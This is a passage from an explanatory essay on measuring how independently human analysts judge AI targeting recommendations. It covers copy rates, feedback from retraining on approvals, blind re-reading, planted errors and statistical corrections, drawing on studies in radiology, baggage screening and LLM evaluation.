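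All these results come from simulations in which the researchers chose how errors entered the labels. In most of the 2022 experiments every false alarm became a label, which corresponds to a copy rate of 1. The targeting problem is also easier in one respect. A patient who dies after a mistaken prediction really has died, but a water truck approved as a target is still a water truck, and somebody could go back and label it correctly.

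Retraining can also go wrong when a prediction was right. If a doctor acts on a correct warning and saves the patient, the record makes the warning look false. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) shows that replacing a risk score with one trained on data collected after people began acting on the old score leads to miscalibration, meaning the predicted risks no longer match the real ones. The launcher beside a hospital is a similar case, because the software recognised it correctly but the analyst's response produced a label that makes the software look wrong.

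A model can also become less accurate if it isn't updated, as happened with the snow in Ukraine. *Self-Updating Models with Error Remediation* (2020), from a conference on AI for military operations, tested models that retrain on their own predictions, without human labels. They generally did better on new data than models that never updated. The framework selects which predictions to use and tries to correct errors in them, which may explain why it avoided the decline in the hospital simulations. So training on a model's own output isn't always harmful, particularly when conditions have changed and the model is still right about most new data.

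### Can partial correction improve a model over several rounds?

One argument for training on approvals is that analysts who copy the machine's recommendation 80 per cent of the time still correct some mistakes, and these corrections could accumulate. The argument holds under certain conditions, which the water truck example helps to identify.

Suppose the new model reproduces the analysts' labels in proportion, and doesn't settle on the commoner one. After the first round it calls 830 of the 1,000 trucks launchers. Analysts then review all the trucks again, still copying 80 per cent of the time, and the number they label as launchers is

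0.8 × 830 + 0.2 × 150 = 694

Further rounds give 585 and then 498, and the number eventually settles at 150, the same number blind analysts would have produced at the start. As long as the copy rate is below 1, copying slows the correction but doesn't stop it.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves a more general result of this kind. In a linear model with a suitable limit on the size of its coefficients, repeated retraining converges on whatever part of the outcomes doesn't depend on the model, even if that part is weak compared with the model's own influence. Contrary to a common worry, then, feedback doesn't have to amplify a model's behaviour. We can calculate the strength of the feedback from two successive updates. In the truck example, the number of launcher labels falls by 170 and then by 136, and 136 / 170 is 0.8, the copy rate.

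The stable signal in a targeting record is the analysts' judgement, which may be wrong. If analysts who couldn't see the machine's recommendations would mistake 60 per cent of water trucks for launchers, the number labelled as launchers would settle at 600 in every 1,000 over successive rounds of training.

The bigger problem is the assumption that the new model reproduces the labels in proportion. A model that learns only the more common label calls all 1,000 trucks launchers after every round, because each round produces 830 approvals and 170 rejections. The corrections accumulate only if the corrected trucks have some feature that the model can learn to recognize. Suppose 200 of the trucks have a visible hose, and analysts study those but accept the software's label for the other 800. They still reject 170 trucks, but most labels on trucks with hoses are right, so the new model can learn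 that a hose means a water truck. The other 800 stay mislabeled until analysts begin to study some of them. Two sets of labels with the same approval rate can therefore produce different models.

In *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) state that if people's answers with the model's help are closer to the truth than the model's own, each new model trained on those answers is at least as good as the last, until it reaches a stable point. If people make the answers worse, the models decline to a stable point. A firm that never measures the truth can't tell which is happening, because the model and the people agree at any stable point.

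In the copy model, the analysts' labels are more accurate than the software only if the analysts would be more accurate than it without its help. If the software's precision is 0.80, the copying analysts' labels are right 81 per cent of the time, a small improvement. If its precision is 0.90, their labels are right only 89 per cent of the time, so a model that reproduced them faithfully would be slightly worse than the software. A model that learns the more common label would avoid that decline because it ignores the analysts' occasional mistakes, but it would also ignore their occasional corrections.

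Sühr and colleagues used the knapsack problem to test how much people improve on a model's answers. In this problem, a person chooses from 18 items to pack as much value as possible under a weight limit. The researchers recruited 1,408 people, analysed 1,289, and gave some of them suggestions from one of six models, whose solutions averaged between 72 and 92 per cent of the best possible value. People who saw the weakest model's suggestions reached 89.4 per cent, and those who saw the strongest model's reached 92.6 per cent, which wasn't significantly better than that model alone. The researchers infer that a firm could start with a poor model and still arrive at about 92 per cent after several rounds.

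The result shows that people can improve greatly on bad suggestions, but the task made that easy. People without suggestions already reached about 90 per cent, and the screen displayed the value of both their own solution and the model's, so anyone could see which was better, whereas an analyst looking at a water truck gets no such score. The researchers also did not retrain a model on the participants' answers. They trained all six models on perfect solutions and inferred the later rounds by assuming that each new model would copy the previous round's answers perfectly.

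Developers could also collect corrections where they are most useful. *Careful Judge* (2026) describes CARE, a system that asks a person for feedback when the AI is uncertain and uses past feedback to adjust later predictions and confidence levels. In tests on language, vision, driving and robotics data, it needed substantially fewer human answers while keeping its decisions in line with people's. Such a system would improve quickly on vehicles it is uncertain about. But if the old model is confident that a water truck is a launcher, the system would not ask anyone about it, and the mistake would remain unless developers also sent analysts some confident cases.

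## When does an approval carry a judgement of the analyst's own?

Some approvals reflect a good deal of knowledge and judgement that the software didn't supply. The analyst may know from a radio intercept that a missile unit moved into the valley on Tuesday. They may have rejected a dozen recommendations that morning, or taken a course that taught them to distrust the software's yellow box. An evaluator who treated every approval as a copy of the software's recommendation would discard evidence about the targets.

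### Would the analyst have rejected a wrong recommendation?

These are reasons to trust an approval only if the analyst would have rejected the same recommendation had it been wrong. Over many recommendations, this depends on how often the analyst approves wrong ones, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

An approval passes this test most easily when the analyst has evidence that the machine lacked. Suppose intercept operators pick up a certain radio signal near a launcher 70 per cent of the time, and near a lorry that the software mistakes for a launcher 5 per cent of the time. If an analyst approves only vehicles with the signal, an approval has a likelihood ratio of 14 and raises the probability that the recommendation is right from 0.80 to 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the blind image analyst in the earlier example. Seeing the recommendation first does not change this result.

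Analysts may be more likely to use outside knowledge as a veto, approving a target unless they have evidence against it. If a local source contradicts 30 per cent of wrong recommendations and 2 per cent of right ones, such an analyst approves 70 per cent of the wrong ones and 98 per cent of the right ones. A right recommendation is then only 1.4 times as likely to be approved as a wrong one, and approval raises the probability that a recommendation is right from 0.80 to 0.85. The analyst does have outside knowledge, but most of their approvals come from cases where the source provided no evidence about the target. An evaluator could separate these from approvals based on supporting evidence if analysts recorded the evidence for each one.

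Outside evidence can also be less separate from the software's recommendation than it looks. Operators who interpret a faint signal after hearing that there is a launcher at certain coordinates may find what they expect. If the software already combines intercepts with its images, its precision of 0.80 includes them, so an evaluator who credits the analyst with the intercept counts it twice.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists judge chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI had never used. The history brought the radiologists' probabilities 4 per cent closer to the verdict of a panel of five chest specialists. The AI's predictions did not bring them closer on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent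 of the radiologists. A person who has information the machine did not use may therefore contribute more than one who sees the same image as a more accurate machine.

Frequent rejections are weaker support. In the copy model, an analyst who rejects 25 per cent of recommendations can't be copying more than 75 per cent of them, so a high rejection rate limits how much copying is possible. But the analyst may still be rejecting at random or for reasons other than identification. Rejections support an analyst's approvals only if most of the rejected recommendations were wrong and the analyst examined the approved ones just as carefully. An analyst who rejects every blurred picture and accepts every sharp one could have a high rejection rate and still approve every recommended decoy whose picture is sharp.

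Training analysts to be more sceptical can make their approvals more informative without making them better at reading images. If the blind analyst demanded stronger evidence before approving, they might accept 70 per cent of correct recommendations instead of 85, and 6 per cent of wrong ones instead of 15. An approval would then raise the probability that the recommendation is correct to 0.98, but a rejection would lower it only to 0.56, because the analyst would now reject 30 per cent of the real launchers. The sceptical participants in the emissions experiment made the same trade-off.

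### Answering before seeing the recommendation

The most direct way to find out what an analyst would have said without the machine is to ask them before showing them its answer. Experiments such as *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) do this by having people make a prediction about a person before and after seeing an AI's. Only the first prediction is a blind label, because the second mixes the participant's own judgement with the AI's.

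Much of an expert's revised judgement can come from the AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, experts' revised assessments were typically about halfway between their own first assessment and the AI's. The experts moved towards the advice whether it would make their answers better or worse, and they moved further under time pressure.

A revised answer isn't blind, even if it comes weeks after the first. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents classified mammograms without help, then classified them again four weeks later with the AI's output and their own earlier answers in front of them. The researchers warn that the second readings show how people reassess a case in an anchored setting and should not be treated as independent interpretations.

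A targeting log should therefore keep both the analyst's first answer and the final decision. If the final decision overwrites the first answer, the label is lost, and the evaluator can no longer tell an analyst who agreed all along from one who switched to the machine's answer. This matters because people are poor at judging when to switch. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted people's first answers, it was right about 62 per cent of the time. People switched to its answer in 34 per cent of the cases where it was right and 20 per cent of those where it was wrong. On those averages, a switch raises the probability that the AI is right only from 62 to about 73 per cent. When people kept their own answer, the AI was still right 57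 per cent of the time.

Berger and colleagues propose never showing people the AI's answer. One person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second unaided person decides. This did better on all ten datasets than the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. The overall gain was 4.45 percentage points. The researchers simulated the procedure by combining unaided answers people had already given, so nobody has shown that it works as well in a busy office. It also needs a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases.

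The outcomes of this procedure aren't blind labels, though, because the AI's answer counts as a vote. An evaluator needs to keep the two people's separate answers.

### How much the order matters to professionals

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders of work. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present in each. Eleven saw the AI's predictions from the start. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the predictions and could revise those answers.

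Radiologists who saw the AI's output before answering marked 71 per cent of the findings it had flagged, compared with 65 per cent for those who answered before seeing it. For findings that need urgent care, the figures were 67 and 65 per cent, so nearly all of the difference came from less serious findings. The difference was also larger for findings that radiologists tend to disagree about.

In the experiment, the AI put a red triangle next to any finding it rated at 60 per cent likely or more. Findings just below that line are almost as likely to be real as findings just above it, so a large jump in marking at the line suggests that radiologists were responding to the triangle. Among radiologists who saw the AI's output first, the share who marked a finding rose from 20 per cent just below the line to 48 per cent just above it. Among those who answered before seeing it, the share rose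 from 25 to 40 per cent. This second group changed only 70 of its 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, so little of its 15-point rise can be due to the triangle. The first group's rise was 13 points larger, which is a fair estimate of the triangle's effect on borderline cases.

The published error rates also give the likelihood ratio of an approval for findings on which radiologists usually agree. Radiologists who saw the AI's answer first approved 89 per cent of its right flags and 41 per cent of its wrong ones, a ratio of 2.2. Those who answered first approved 92 per cent and 36 per cent, a ratio of 2.6. If 80 per cent of the AI's flags were right, an approval would raise the probability that a flag is right to 0.90 when radiologists saw the AI first and 0.91 when they answered first. This small difference could be due to chance, since there were so few radiologists. Trained professionals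 who have to look at every image may lose much less by seeing the answer first than the laboratory participants described earlier.

The researchers asked the radiologists about every finding in every image, so the questions gave them no hint about what the AI had flagged. But if an analyst's queue contains only objects that the software has recommended, the analyst knows it flagged each one, even when the word "launcher" is hidden. Their first answer is blind only if the queue also includes objects that the software passed over, and the analyst can't tell which are which.

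*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes a labelling project at the language-learning company Duolingo that handled this problem well in some respects. The team needed labels for what a sentence reveals about its speaker, such as whether the speaker is a parent or a vegetarian. They had too many sentences to relabel, so they ran language models over them and chose a sample with about twice as many cases where the models disagreed with the old labels as cases where they agreed. The annotators then judged the sentences themselves before anyone considered the models' output. Because the sample included both kinds of case, a sentence's selection didn't reveal what any model had said about it.

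The project then lost some of this independence in review. A senior expert checked a random sample of the labels, as well as selected cases where an annotator disagreed with a model. The review of disagreements could only leave a label alone or move it towards the model, and only the random audit could catch mistakes that an annotator and a model shared. The expert kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it, which limits the loss of independence.

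### What answering first costs

Asking for an answer first may slow people down, although the evidence is mixed. In the veterinary study, both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 doctors diagnosed written cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Doctors who answered before consulting it took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw its analysis first, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers left out six doctors who had not followed the procedure, the difference grew to 92 seconds, or about 15 per cent, and became statistically significant.

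A targeting cell would probably lose more time than this. The doctors and radiologists had to study each case anyway, but an analyst who copies the machine needs only a second or two to click "accept", so answering first would add all the time it takes to judge the picture. The delay would be longest where copying is most common, so a large slowdown would suggest that many of the old approvals were copied.

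The other drawback of answering first is losing some of the machine's help. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 per cent, and those who answered first scored 82 per cent after revising. That difference was not significant, but the doctors who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts a doctor would act on. The doctors who answered first left a record of what they thought without the AI. Those initial answers scored 75 per cent, so revising them recovered most of the benefit.

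The veterinary radiologists recovered less because they hardly revised anything. Those who answered before seeing the AI's output called the AI useful on 17 per cent of images, compared with 36 per cent for those who saw it first, and some complained that it interrupted their work. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. For urgent findings that a radiologist had marked and the AI had not, they wanted a second opinion 9 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for those who saw the AI's output first. Seeing the AI's output first can therefore prompt useful checks as well as discourage them.

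Dietz, a computer scientist at the University of New Hampshire, raises a deeper objection in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, an essay on grading the output of language models. She agrees that people who review a machine's grade tend to rubber-stamp it, and that feeding their corrections back to the machine contaminates it. But she argues that having people grade first creates another problem, because it leaves them without support. Two people who have to give a long answer a single score against a complicated standard will read the standard differently or overlook different things. People also change their criteria as they go, which researchers call *criteria drift*.

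There is evidence that unaided expert labels can be this unreliable. In the veterinary study, ten to thirteen radiologists labelled each X-ray without seeing one another's answers. Their agreement was only 0.44 on a version of kappa for several raters, though the researchers had chosen difficult images. At Duolingo, kappa between the old and new labels for whether a speaker was male or female was above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian but below 0.1 in English and Chinese. Much of that gap came from how annotators had inferred gender, so a change in the labelling rules can change the labels more than a machine does.

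How much this undermines blind labels depends on the source of the noise, because random errors average out but errors that follow the machine's don't. Drift in an analyst's criteria averages out if it depends on mood or the time of day, but not if it depends on what the machine sends them. Analysts who see only flagged vehicles for a month may come to accept a looser idea of what a launcher looks like and carry it into their blind answers.

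Dietz proposes that experts decide which pieces of information a good answer must contain, and that software search for them in large amounts of text. In targeting, analysts would list the features that distinguish a launcher from a lorry before seeing any recommendation, and software would look for those features. This would keep the criteria steady, but the judgement about each vehicle would come from the software, including any mistake in recognising a tube. It would be safer for the analyst to record each vehicle's features, which is easier than giving a single verdict and still doesn't depend on the machine. The objection also matters less for identifying vehicles than for deciding whether a building is a command post, which is closer to grading an essay.

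### Blind analysts can make the machine's mistakes

The veterinary study also shows that a blind label can be far from independent. When a finding was absent, the radiologists who answered first wrongly marked it in 6 per cent of the cases where the AI had correctly left it unmarked, and in 36 per cent of the cases where the AI had wrongly flagged it. They revised so few answers that the AI can have caused only a few percentage points of this difference. Most of it must come from images that mislead both radiologists and the AI, or from mistakes in the answer key, which was itself a majority vote of radiologists.

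Agarwal and colleagues found the same pattern in people. Among patients with the same diagnosis, radiologists who hadn't seen the AI's predictions still gave higher probabilities of disease where the AI did. Both were looking at the same X-ray. In the procedure that Berger and colleagues simulated, the second group of people hadn't seen the AI's answers, but they rejected its wrong ones only 47 per cent of the time. As a result, the procedure did about 12 points worse than ordinary AI advice on the cases where the AI was wrong. It did better overall because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time.

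An enemy can cause such errors deliberately. Suppose that half of the software's wrong recommendations are lorries and half are inflatable decoys built to look like real launchers from above. Blind analysts accept 15 per cent of the lorries but 90 per cent of the decoys. Suppose a heat sensor detects a warm engine in 70 per cent of launchers, 70 per cent of lorries and 10 per cent of decoys.

| Evidence for the recommendation | If a launcher | If a decoy | If a lorry | Probability right |
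|---|---|---|---|---|
| One blind analyst approves | 85% | 90% | 15% | 0.87 |
| Three blind analysts all approve | 61% | 73% | 0.3% | 0.87 |
| One blind analyst approves and the engine is warm | 60% | 9% | 11% | 0.96 |

The second and third analysts almost rule out a lorry but do nothing to rule out a decoy, so the probability that the target is a real launcher barely changes. The heat sensor can't tell a launcher from a lorry, but it adds far more than two more people looking at the same picture, because a rubber launcher that fools every analyst has no engine to give off heat. Poor images have a similar effect to decoys. If haze hides the feature that distinguishes two vehicles, no analyst can recover it from that image, however independently they work.

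Analysts can also learn the machine's mistakes during their own training. If instructors taught from the approval record in the water truck example, trainees would learn that a water truck is a launcher, just as the next model would. They would then label water trucks as launchers even without seeing the recommendation, so comparing their answers with and without it would show no copying. The opportunity for this exists in practice, since Mars already uses its AI to help radiologists label new training data, and nearly half of the radiologists in the study had done such labelling.

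Written rules can pass on errors in the same way. The Duolingo team used GPT-4o to find patterns in sample sentences, and language experts turned its suggestions into guidelines for the annotators. The team later included those rules in the instructions when it tested language models. Without them, GPT-4.1's F1 score for recognising meat-eaters fell from 85.7 to 51.7. Sharing good rules is sensible, but annotators and models will both follow a wrong rule, and their agreement won't reveal the mistake.

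The analyst can also influence the machine. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, when doctors entered their three diagnoses first, all three appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 48 per cent of the sampled cases. When the AI answered first, this happened in 3 per cent. An analyst who describes a vehicle to a chat-based assistant before asking what it is may get their own opinion back, so answering first protects the label only if the machine has no access to the answer.

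### How radiologists combine their own reading with the machine's

An analyst who has a judgement of their own must still decide how much weight to give the machine's. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists did this by comparing what each one said about the same patients with and without the AI. They used a modified version of Bayes' rule:

log odds with the AI = *b* × log likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction + *d* × log odds from the radiologist's own reading

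A radiologist who weighed the prediction and their own reading correctly would have *b* and *d* equal to 1. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*. A prediction that should have multiplied the odds by 10 multiplied them by only about 1.8. The radiologists gave their own reading most of the weight it should have had. The researchers call this *automation neglect*, the reverse of automation bias.

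The second error was *signal dependence neglect*. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as if it came from a separate source, although both had used the same X-ray. Suppose a disease affects 10 per cent of patients, and a radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray and puts the probability at 60 per cent. The AI's prediction is 30 per cent. Taken alone, that is evidence for the disease, because 30 is higher than 10. But the prediction is based on the same X-ray, including the shadow, and is lower than the radiologist's estimate, which may well be a reason for the radiologist to lower it. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would raise it to 67 per cent.

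This explains why a good AI didn't help on average. Its predictions improved the radiologists' judgements when it was confident that a disease was absent, and made them worse when it was unsure. About 60 per cent of the participants had used AI tools for radiology before. All of them had received 50 worked examples and figures on this AI's accuracy, and had passed a comprehension test. A cash bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. Telling analysts how often the software is right may not teach them how much of its evidence they have already seen.

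The two errors affect labels differently. Automation neglect makes the radiologist's answer less accurate but keeps it closer to their own judgement, which is better for an evaluator though worse for the patient. A radiologist who gave the AI its proper weight would make better decisions but, as with reasoned deference, leave a less independent record. Signal dependence neglect reduces both accuracy and independence. An analyst who thinks a blurred vehicle might be a launcher, and then sees that the software has also identified it as one, may take this for a second opinion and approve. The approval is partly the analyst's own judgement, but part of their confidence comes from counting the same pixels twice.

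Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with the AI's help. In a targeting cell, a similar division would produce blind labels during ordinary work, from the cases that analysts judged without the AI. But the researchers' scheme assigns cases by the AI's own predictions, and leaving people out makes most sense where the AI is confident, so an analyst would never see a decoy that the software confidently called a launcher.

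## How can one measure how independent approvals are, and correct for it?

The running example assumed a copy rate of 0.8. An evaluator can measure this rate by having people judge some of the same objects without seeing the machine's recommendation, inserting recommendations known to be wrong, or varying the machine's suggestion at random. All three methods recover the 0.8, but they rest on different assumptions, and showing analysts false suggestions is unsafe in live operations.

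### Blind re-reading

The evaluator draws a random sample of approved and rejected recommendations from the log, removes the labels and gives the pictures to analysts who haven't seen them. The evaluator also mixes in objects that the software passed over, so that the analysts can't assume every object was recommended, and leaves those objects out of the calculation.

In the example, blind analysts reject 29 per cent of the recommendations, but the log shows rejections in only 5.8 per cent. In the copy model an analyst can reject only after looking, so the logged rate is the blind rate multiplied by the share of cases in which the analyst looked:

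0.058 = (1 − copy rate) × 0.29

copy rate = 1 − 0.058 / 0.29 = 0.8

The evaluator doesn't need to know what any of the vehicles really were. It also doesn't matter here if blind analysts tend to make the same mistakes as the software, because the comparison is between people who saw the label and people who didn't. With 400 re-reads, the blind rejection rate could be off by about 4.5 points either way by chance, which would put the copy rate between 0.76 and 0.83. At 72 seconds each, the time per decision implied by the Army's goal, 400 re-reads would take eight hours, or 16 with an equal number of passed-over objects mixed in.

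Tuberculosis laboratories re-read samples this way as quality control. In *External quality assessment for acid fast bacilli smear microscopy*, a study in eastern Ethiopia, a senior technologist re-examined slides collected every quarter from small laboratories without seeing the original results, and a third technologist settled disagreements. In Addis Ababa, *External quality assessment of AFB smear microscopy performances and its associated factors* found disagreement on 9 of 283 slides, and in seven of those the first laboratory had missed the bacteria. But 19 of the 33 laboratories had not stored their slides, so nobody could check their readings. To run the same kind of check, a targeting cell would have to keep each image as the analyst saw it.

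The same calculation can be done on a far larger scale with data from breast screening in England, where two readers examine each woman's mammograms and the second can sometimes see the first's decision. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared blind and unblinded second reading using records of 1,119,191 women at 43 centres. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests, the second reader disagreed 38.6 per cent of the time if blind to that decision and 33.0 per cent if able to see it. By the copy formula, second readers who could see the decision behaved as if they copied about one recall in seven.

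Over all the women, disagreement was 3.57 per cent with blinding and 3.37 per cent without. The difference looks small because blinding had an effect only when the first reader recalled the woman, which happened for about 5 per cent of women. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, the second reader's recall rate was about the same whether or not they knew the first reader's decision.

Blinding was not assigned at random in this study, and most centres either always or never blinded the second reader. Even first readers, who had no earlier decision to see, recalled fewer women where the second reader was blind, so the centres differed in other ways. After the researchers adjusted for the woman's age, her screening history, the reader and the centre, their figures for first-time attenders give a copy rate of 0.16, much the same as before. The second readers were also following a colleague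 rather than a machine.

### Planted errors

A *planted error* is a recommendation that the evaluator knows to be wrong, such as a picture of a lorry with the label "launcher". In the example, the analyst approves 83 per cent of wrong recommendations. Some of those approvals are the analyst's own mistakes, because blind analysts accept 15 per cent of the same pictures. The copy rate is the share of the remaining 85 per cent that seeing the label adds:

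(0.83 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15) = 0.8

The 15 per cent has to come from blind analysts judging the same planted pictures, because these may be easier or harder to judge than the software's natural mistakes. With 100 planted errors, chance alone could put the estimate anywhere from 0.71 to 0.89. Whether or not the copy model is right, this extra work shows the evaluator directly how often analysts approve wrong recommendations, which matters most for what an approval is worth.

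For years, airports have used *threat image projection*, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag during live screening. They do this partly because real threats are so rare that screeners tend to miss them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall short of a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. At the European airport they studied, screeners caught 88 per cent of the projected threats.

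The researchers asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images and found that 34 per cent looked unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object or float at an odd angle. Others showed a weapon where no attacker would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65 per cent of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8 per cent of those with the threat in a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how well screeners would detect real threats. They still consider it useful for comparing screeners, because those who do better on projected threats also do better on a certification test.

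A high catch rate on planted errors could mislead a targeting cell in the same way. Analysts who learn that fakes have a certain look, or arrive on certain days, can catch them while copying the machine's answer on everything else. The researchers suggest preparing complete fake images in advance and checking their quality. This works only where screeners can't see the real bag, and image analysts can almost never see the real object.

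Projected threats, however, measure whether screeners find a gun that nothing has pointed out, not whether they defer to a machine. An analyst facing a planted error has to contradict the machine. A closer equivalent of a projected gun would be a launcher that the software is set to leave unmarked, which would test how often analysts notice the software's omissions.

Planting errors also changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. If software is right 99 per cent of the time and an evaluator makes 5 per cent of the queue planted errors, wrong recommendations become about six times as common, and analysts who notice will probably check more. Airports want the extra checking, but it will lead a researcher to underestimate analysts' copy rate when no errors are planted.

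The main obstacle to planting errors is safety. A screener who misses a projected image of a gun lets nothing dangerous through. But an analyst who approves a planted launcher has endorsed a strike on a real lorry or an empty field, and the approval could reach people who don't know it was a test. Evaluators should therefore plant errors only in exercises or in stored images on a system with no connection to weapons. However, analysts in an exercise know that nobody will die, so they may behave differently.

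ICO's *Human review*, guidance for civilian decisions from Britain's data protection regulator, suggests related "mystery shopping" exercises, which give reviewers deliberately misleading information to make sure that their input is meaningful. Even when such tests are run, their results may not be usable. In 2016 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that airports were not submitting complete threat image results to the national database, although the rules required it, because software was incompatible and results were not uploaded automatically.

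### Suggestions varied at random

The evaluator can also show the same picture to two groups of analysts, labelled "launcher" for one group and "lorry" for the other, and compare their answers. The Anthropic trial used this design.

Suppose analysts copy the label 80 per cent of the time and otherwise judge the picture themselves, with a 15 per cent error rate. If the picture shows a lorry, they call it a launcher 83 per cent of the time when the label says "launcher" and 3 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.15) when it says "lorry". If the picture shows a launcher, the figures are 97 and 17 per cent. The difference is 80 percentage points in both cases, which equals the copying rate, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the right answer, as in that trial. Randomisation also removes the doubt about differences between groups that affects the mammogram records.

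A false label is as dangerous as a planted error, so this test should also be confined to exercises. In live work, an evaluator could withhold the label on a random share of cases instead of changing it. This amounts to blind re-reading with the same analysts, pictures and time pressure, but the targeting cell loses the software's help on those cases.

These calculations assume that analysts either copy or judge exactly as they would blind. The next table applies them to analysts who behave differently. The second row is the earlier case in which analysts copy wrong recommendations more often than right ones. The third row is the anchoring example, in which analysts study every picture but accept 94 per cent of launchers and 30 per cent of lorries. This row also assumes that the label "lorry" shifts them by the same amount in the other direction.

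| How the analysts work | Blind re-reading | Planted errors | Varied suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 80% of all recommendations | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Copy 75% of right and 95% of wrong ones | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Never copy, but the label shifts their standard | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

If an evaluator can use two methods and they give clearly different answers, the analysts are not simply copying at a fixed rate. From blind re-reading alone, the evaluator would infer that the analysts in the third row copy a third of recommendations, although they look at every picture.

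### Correcting for the blind readers' own mistakes

In the example, the software's precision is 80 per cent, but blind readers approve only 71 per cent of its recommendations because they make mistakes. An evaluator who knows the readers' error rates can recover the true precision with a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. They developed it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

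The readers' approvals are a mixture of 85 per cent of the right recommendations and 15 per cent of the wrong ones:

0.71 = 0.85 × precision + 0.15 × (1 − precision)

Solving for precision gives

precision = (0.71 − 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.80

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) also gives the formula for the estimator's uncertainty. If the readers' error rates are known exactly, 400 re-reads give a margin of about 6 points either way, so the estimate runs from 74 to 86 per cent. In practice someone has to measure the error rates. If they do so by testing the readers on pictures of 100 known launchers and 100 known lorries, the margin grows to about 10 points.

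Nearly all of the extra uncertainty comes from the launchers, because most recommendations are right and the result therefore depends mainly on how the readers treat launchers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to language models that grade other models' answers. It proposes testing a few cases of each kind first, then dividing the rest of the budget according to where the uncertainty is. It also calculates a margin that works better in small samples. The interval that Rogan and Gladen originally proposed is known to perform poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*.

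Small test sets can make the correction unreliable. In Edwards and colleagues' example, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3 per cent) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test, and the correction reduced this to 2.4 per cent. But the test's false-alarm rate was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive, and the standard error of the corrected figure was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checks an AI judge against human labels. It had only three labels of one kind for a film dataset, and three of its four corrected rates came out below zero. Its labelling form had also shown people the judge's verdict, which the paper acknowledges biased their labels towards it.

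An evaluator could in principle apply the correction to the ordinary approval record. The copying analyst approves 97 per cent of right recommendations and 83 per cent of wrong ones, so

(0.942 − 0.83) / (0.97 − 0.83) = 0.80

But the divisor has shrunk from 0.70 to 0.14, which multiplies any error by five. If the evaluator put the analyst's approval rate for wrong recommendations at 80 per cent instead of 83, the estimate would be 0.84, and at 86 per cent it would be 0.75. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate is unstable when the divisor is small. At a copy rate of 1 the divisor is zero, so the estimate can't be calculated.

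The correction also depends on measuring readers' error rates on cases like those the software recommends. As in the earlier example, readers who accept 15 per cent of ordinary lorries may accept 40 per cent of those the software wrongly flagged. They would then approve 76 per cent of the sample, and correcting with the 15 per cent rate would overestimate precision at 87 per cent. More re-reads would make the evaluator surer of that wrong figure. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), on evaluating language models, makes the general point that a larger calibration sample narrows the interval but does not remove the assumption that the error rates carry over to the target cases. The test pictures for a targeting cell should therefore be past recommendations whose truth someone later established, including plenty of the software's mistakes.

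### A few trusted labels and many approvals

Suppose the evaluator has 10,000 approvals and rejections, and has found out what was really there for a random 400 of them, perhaps from ground photographs. They could estimate precision from the 400 alone. *Prediction-powered inference* is a way of using the other entries as well. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, describe it for cheap machine labels and a small set of human ones, but the arithmetic is the same when the cheap labels are approvals:

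estimate = average cheap label in the large set − average excess of cheap over trusted labels in the small set

In the example, analysts approve 94.2 per cent of recommendations in both the large and small sets, but only 80 per cent of those in the small set are right. Subtracting the 14.2-point excess from the large set's approval rate gives an estimate of 80 per cent. This removes the inflation without requiring an estimate of the copy rate.

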